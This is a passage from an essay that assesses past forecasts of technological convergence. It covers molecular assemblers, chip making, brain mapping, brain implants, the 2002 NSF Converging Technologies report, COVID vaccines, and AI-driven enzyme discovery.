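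The chemist Richard Smalley argued that a molecular assembler could not work, because its "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that an assembler would not need fingers of that kind, and that ribosomes already build complex molecules without them. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can build things, but they work in water with a limited set of ingredients. A 2006 review by the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what the systems Drexler proposed could make, or how fast and accurately they would work, and recommended experiments to find out.

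Faster computers have not removed this obstacle. In the 1990s, Drexler and Merkle were already using computers to design gears and bearings atom by atom. Better simulations could improve the designs, but there is still no way to make the parts. AI may help more, because it has made proteins much easier to design, and Drexler suggested in 1981 that designed proteins could serve as the first molecular machines.

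#### Chips are a different kind of nanotechnology

Chip manufacturers use light to print billions of parts at once. They control how many atoms go into each region on average, but not where every atom goes, so they could make much better chips without getting any closer to an assembler. The name "3-nanometre" chip, which is sometimes treated as evidence that assemblers are close, refers to a generation of technology rather than the size of any part. The transistor gates on such chips are about 48 nanometres apart, or roughly the width of 200 silicon atoms.

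However, chip-making and computing do speed each other up, because engineers also need powerful computers to calculate the patterns that will print correctly. The research effort behind Moore's law suggests that this loop was too weak to produce a spike by itself.

### Brain maps and implants

In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that robots small enough to travel through the brain's blood vessels would be viable by 2030, and that scanning the brain from inside would be one of their main uses. With four years left, nobody has built such robots. This route to progress in brain research depended on nanotechnology, so it stalled when nanotechnology did.

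Neuroscientists have instead mapped dead brains by photographing thin slices of them with electron microscopes. They published a nearly complete map of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and a map of an adult fruit fly's roughly 140,000 neurons in 2024. AI traced most of the fly's neurons through the images, but correcting its mistakes still took about 33 person-years. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons, so the same amount of correction per neuron would take more than 16,000 person-years.

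Between the worm and fly maps, the number of neurons in the largest mapped brain doubled about every 4.3 years. At that rate, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take until the early 2100s. This forecast is unreliable because it rests on two data points, and better AI could bring the date forward considerably. But the amount of data is also a problem. Images of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, take up 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger.

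A wiring map is also much less than an uploaded mind, because it doesn't record how strongly every connection acts or how connections change with experience. A simplified computer model based on the fly map correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. But scientists have had the worm map for forty years and still can't reproduce all of the worm's behaviour.

Brain implants have made more practical progress. In 2004 a paralysed man received a 96-electrode implant that let him move a computer cursor by thought. In a trial published in 2024, a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, used 256 electrodes to produce speech at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of the speed of natural conversation. The system chose from 125,000 words and was right 97.5 percent of the time. The number of electrodes had grown less than threefold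 since 2004, so much of the improvement came from better placement and from AI that decodes the signals.

Newer devices have more electrodes. Neuralink's has 1,024, and the company had about 20 people in its trials by early 2026. Synchron is testing a device that surgeons insert through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but picks up less detailed signals. These trials aim to restore lost abilities, which is far from the augmentation of healthy people that Broderick had in mind.

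The number of neurons that scientists could record at once doubled only every 7.4 years from the 1950s to 2011, according to an analysis by Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording. At that rate, going from a thousand neurons to the whole human brain would take almost 200 years. Newer probes made with chip-manufacturing methods can record more neurons, at least in animals. But better chips don't by themselves make surgery easier, reduce scarring or shorten the years of safety testing.

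Brain research has in turn given computing important ideas, though mostly before Broderick wrote. Early neural networks were based on simplified models of neurons, and studies of vision in cats inspired a type of network that later became standard for recognising images. The recent brain maps have had little visible influence on modern AI systems, which learned mainly from text and images.

### The official version of the premise

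In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a government-sponsored report on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. They argued that the four fields would merge because researchers in all of them were learning to work with matter at the nanometre scale. They thought the results within 10 to 20 years could include fast, direct connections between brains and machines that would transform factory work and driving.

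The report gave no estimate of how strongly progress in one field would speed up another. It quoted a slogan in which cognitive scientists think of something, nanotechnologists build it, biologists put it to use, and computer experts monitor and control it. The slogan describes work passing from one group to the next. Mutual acceleration would also require the computer experts to speed up the cognitive scientists' work.

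Later assessments were mixed. In 2004 the philosopher of science Joachim Schummer examined more than 600 papers from nanotechnology journals and found that most came from separate disciplines that shared little except the prefix "nano". The same year, a European expert group also expected the technologies to converge, but wanted governments to start from social goals rather than from enhancing individuals. Roco, Bainbridge and colleagues, who were not neutral judges, published a more favourable assessment in 2013 and extended the idea to society as a whole. Twenty-four years after the original report, its forecast for brain–machine connections has clearly failed.

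COVID-19 vaccines are a much better example of convergence. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. The vaccine used tiny fatty particles, a product of nanotechnology, to carry genetic instructions into cells. The first volunteer received it in March. Trials and manufacturing then took until December, even with extraordinary funding and urgency. Combining several fields made the design stage extremely fast, but the vaccine did not make any of those fields improve at an ever-increasing rate.

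There may be a stronger loop within biology. In 2026, Anthropic's AI agents searched genomes, found unusual groups of genes, and predicted that some would produce reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. An automated laboratory run by Ginkgo then confirmed, for $14,000, that several of the enzymes worked, according to *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026), a post by a Ginkgo employee on the blog Omics! Omics!. Biologists already use reverse transcriptases to prepare RNA for sequencing, so a better one could produce more data for AI to search. The blogger complains that making the DNA for such experiments is still too slow and expensive. If AI also found enzymes that made DNA synthesis cheaper, each round of experiments could speed up the next, but nobody has measured how large that effect would be.
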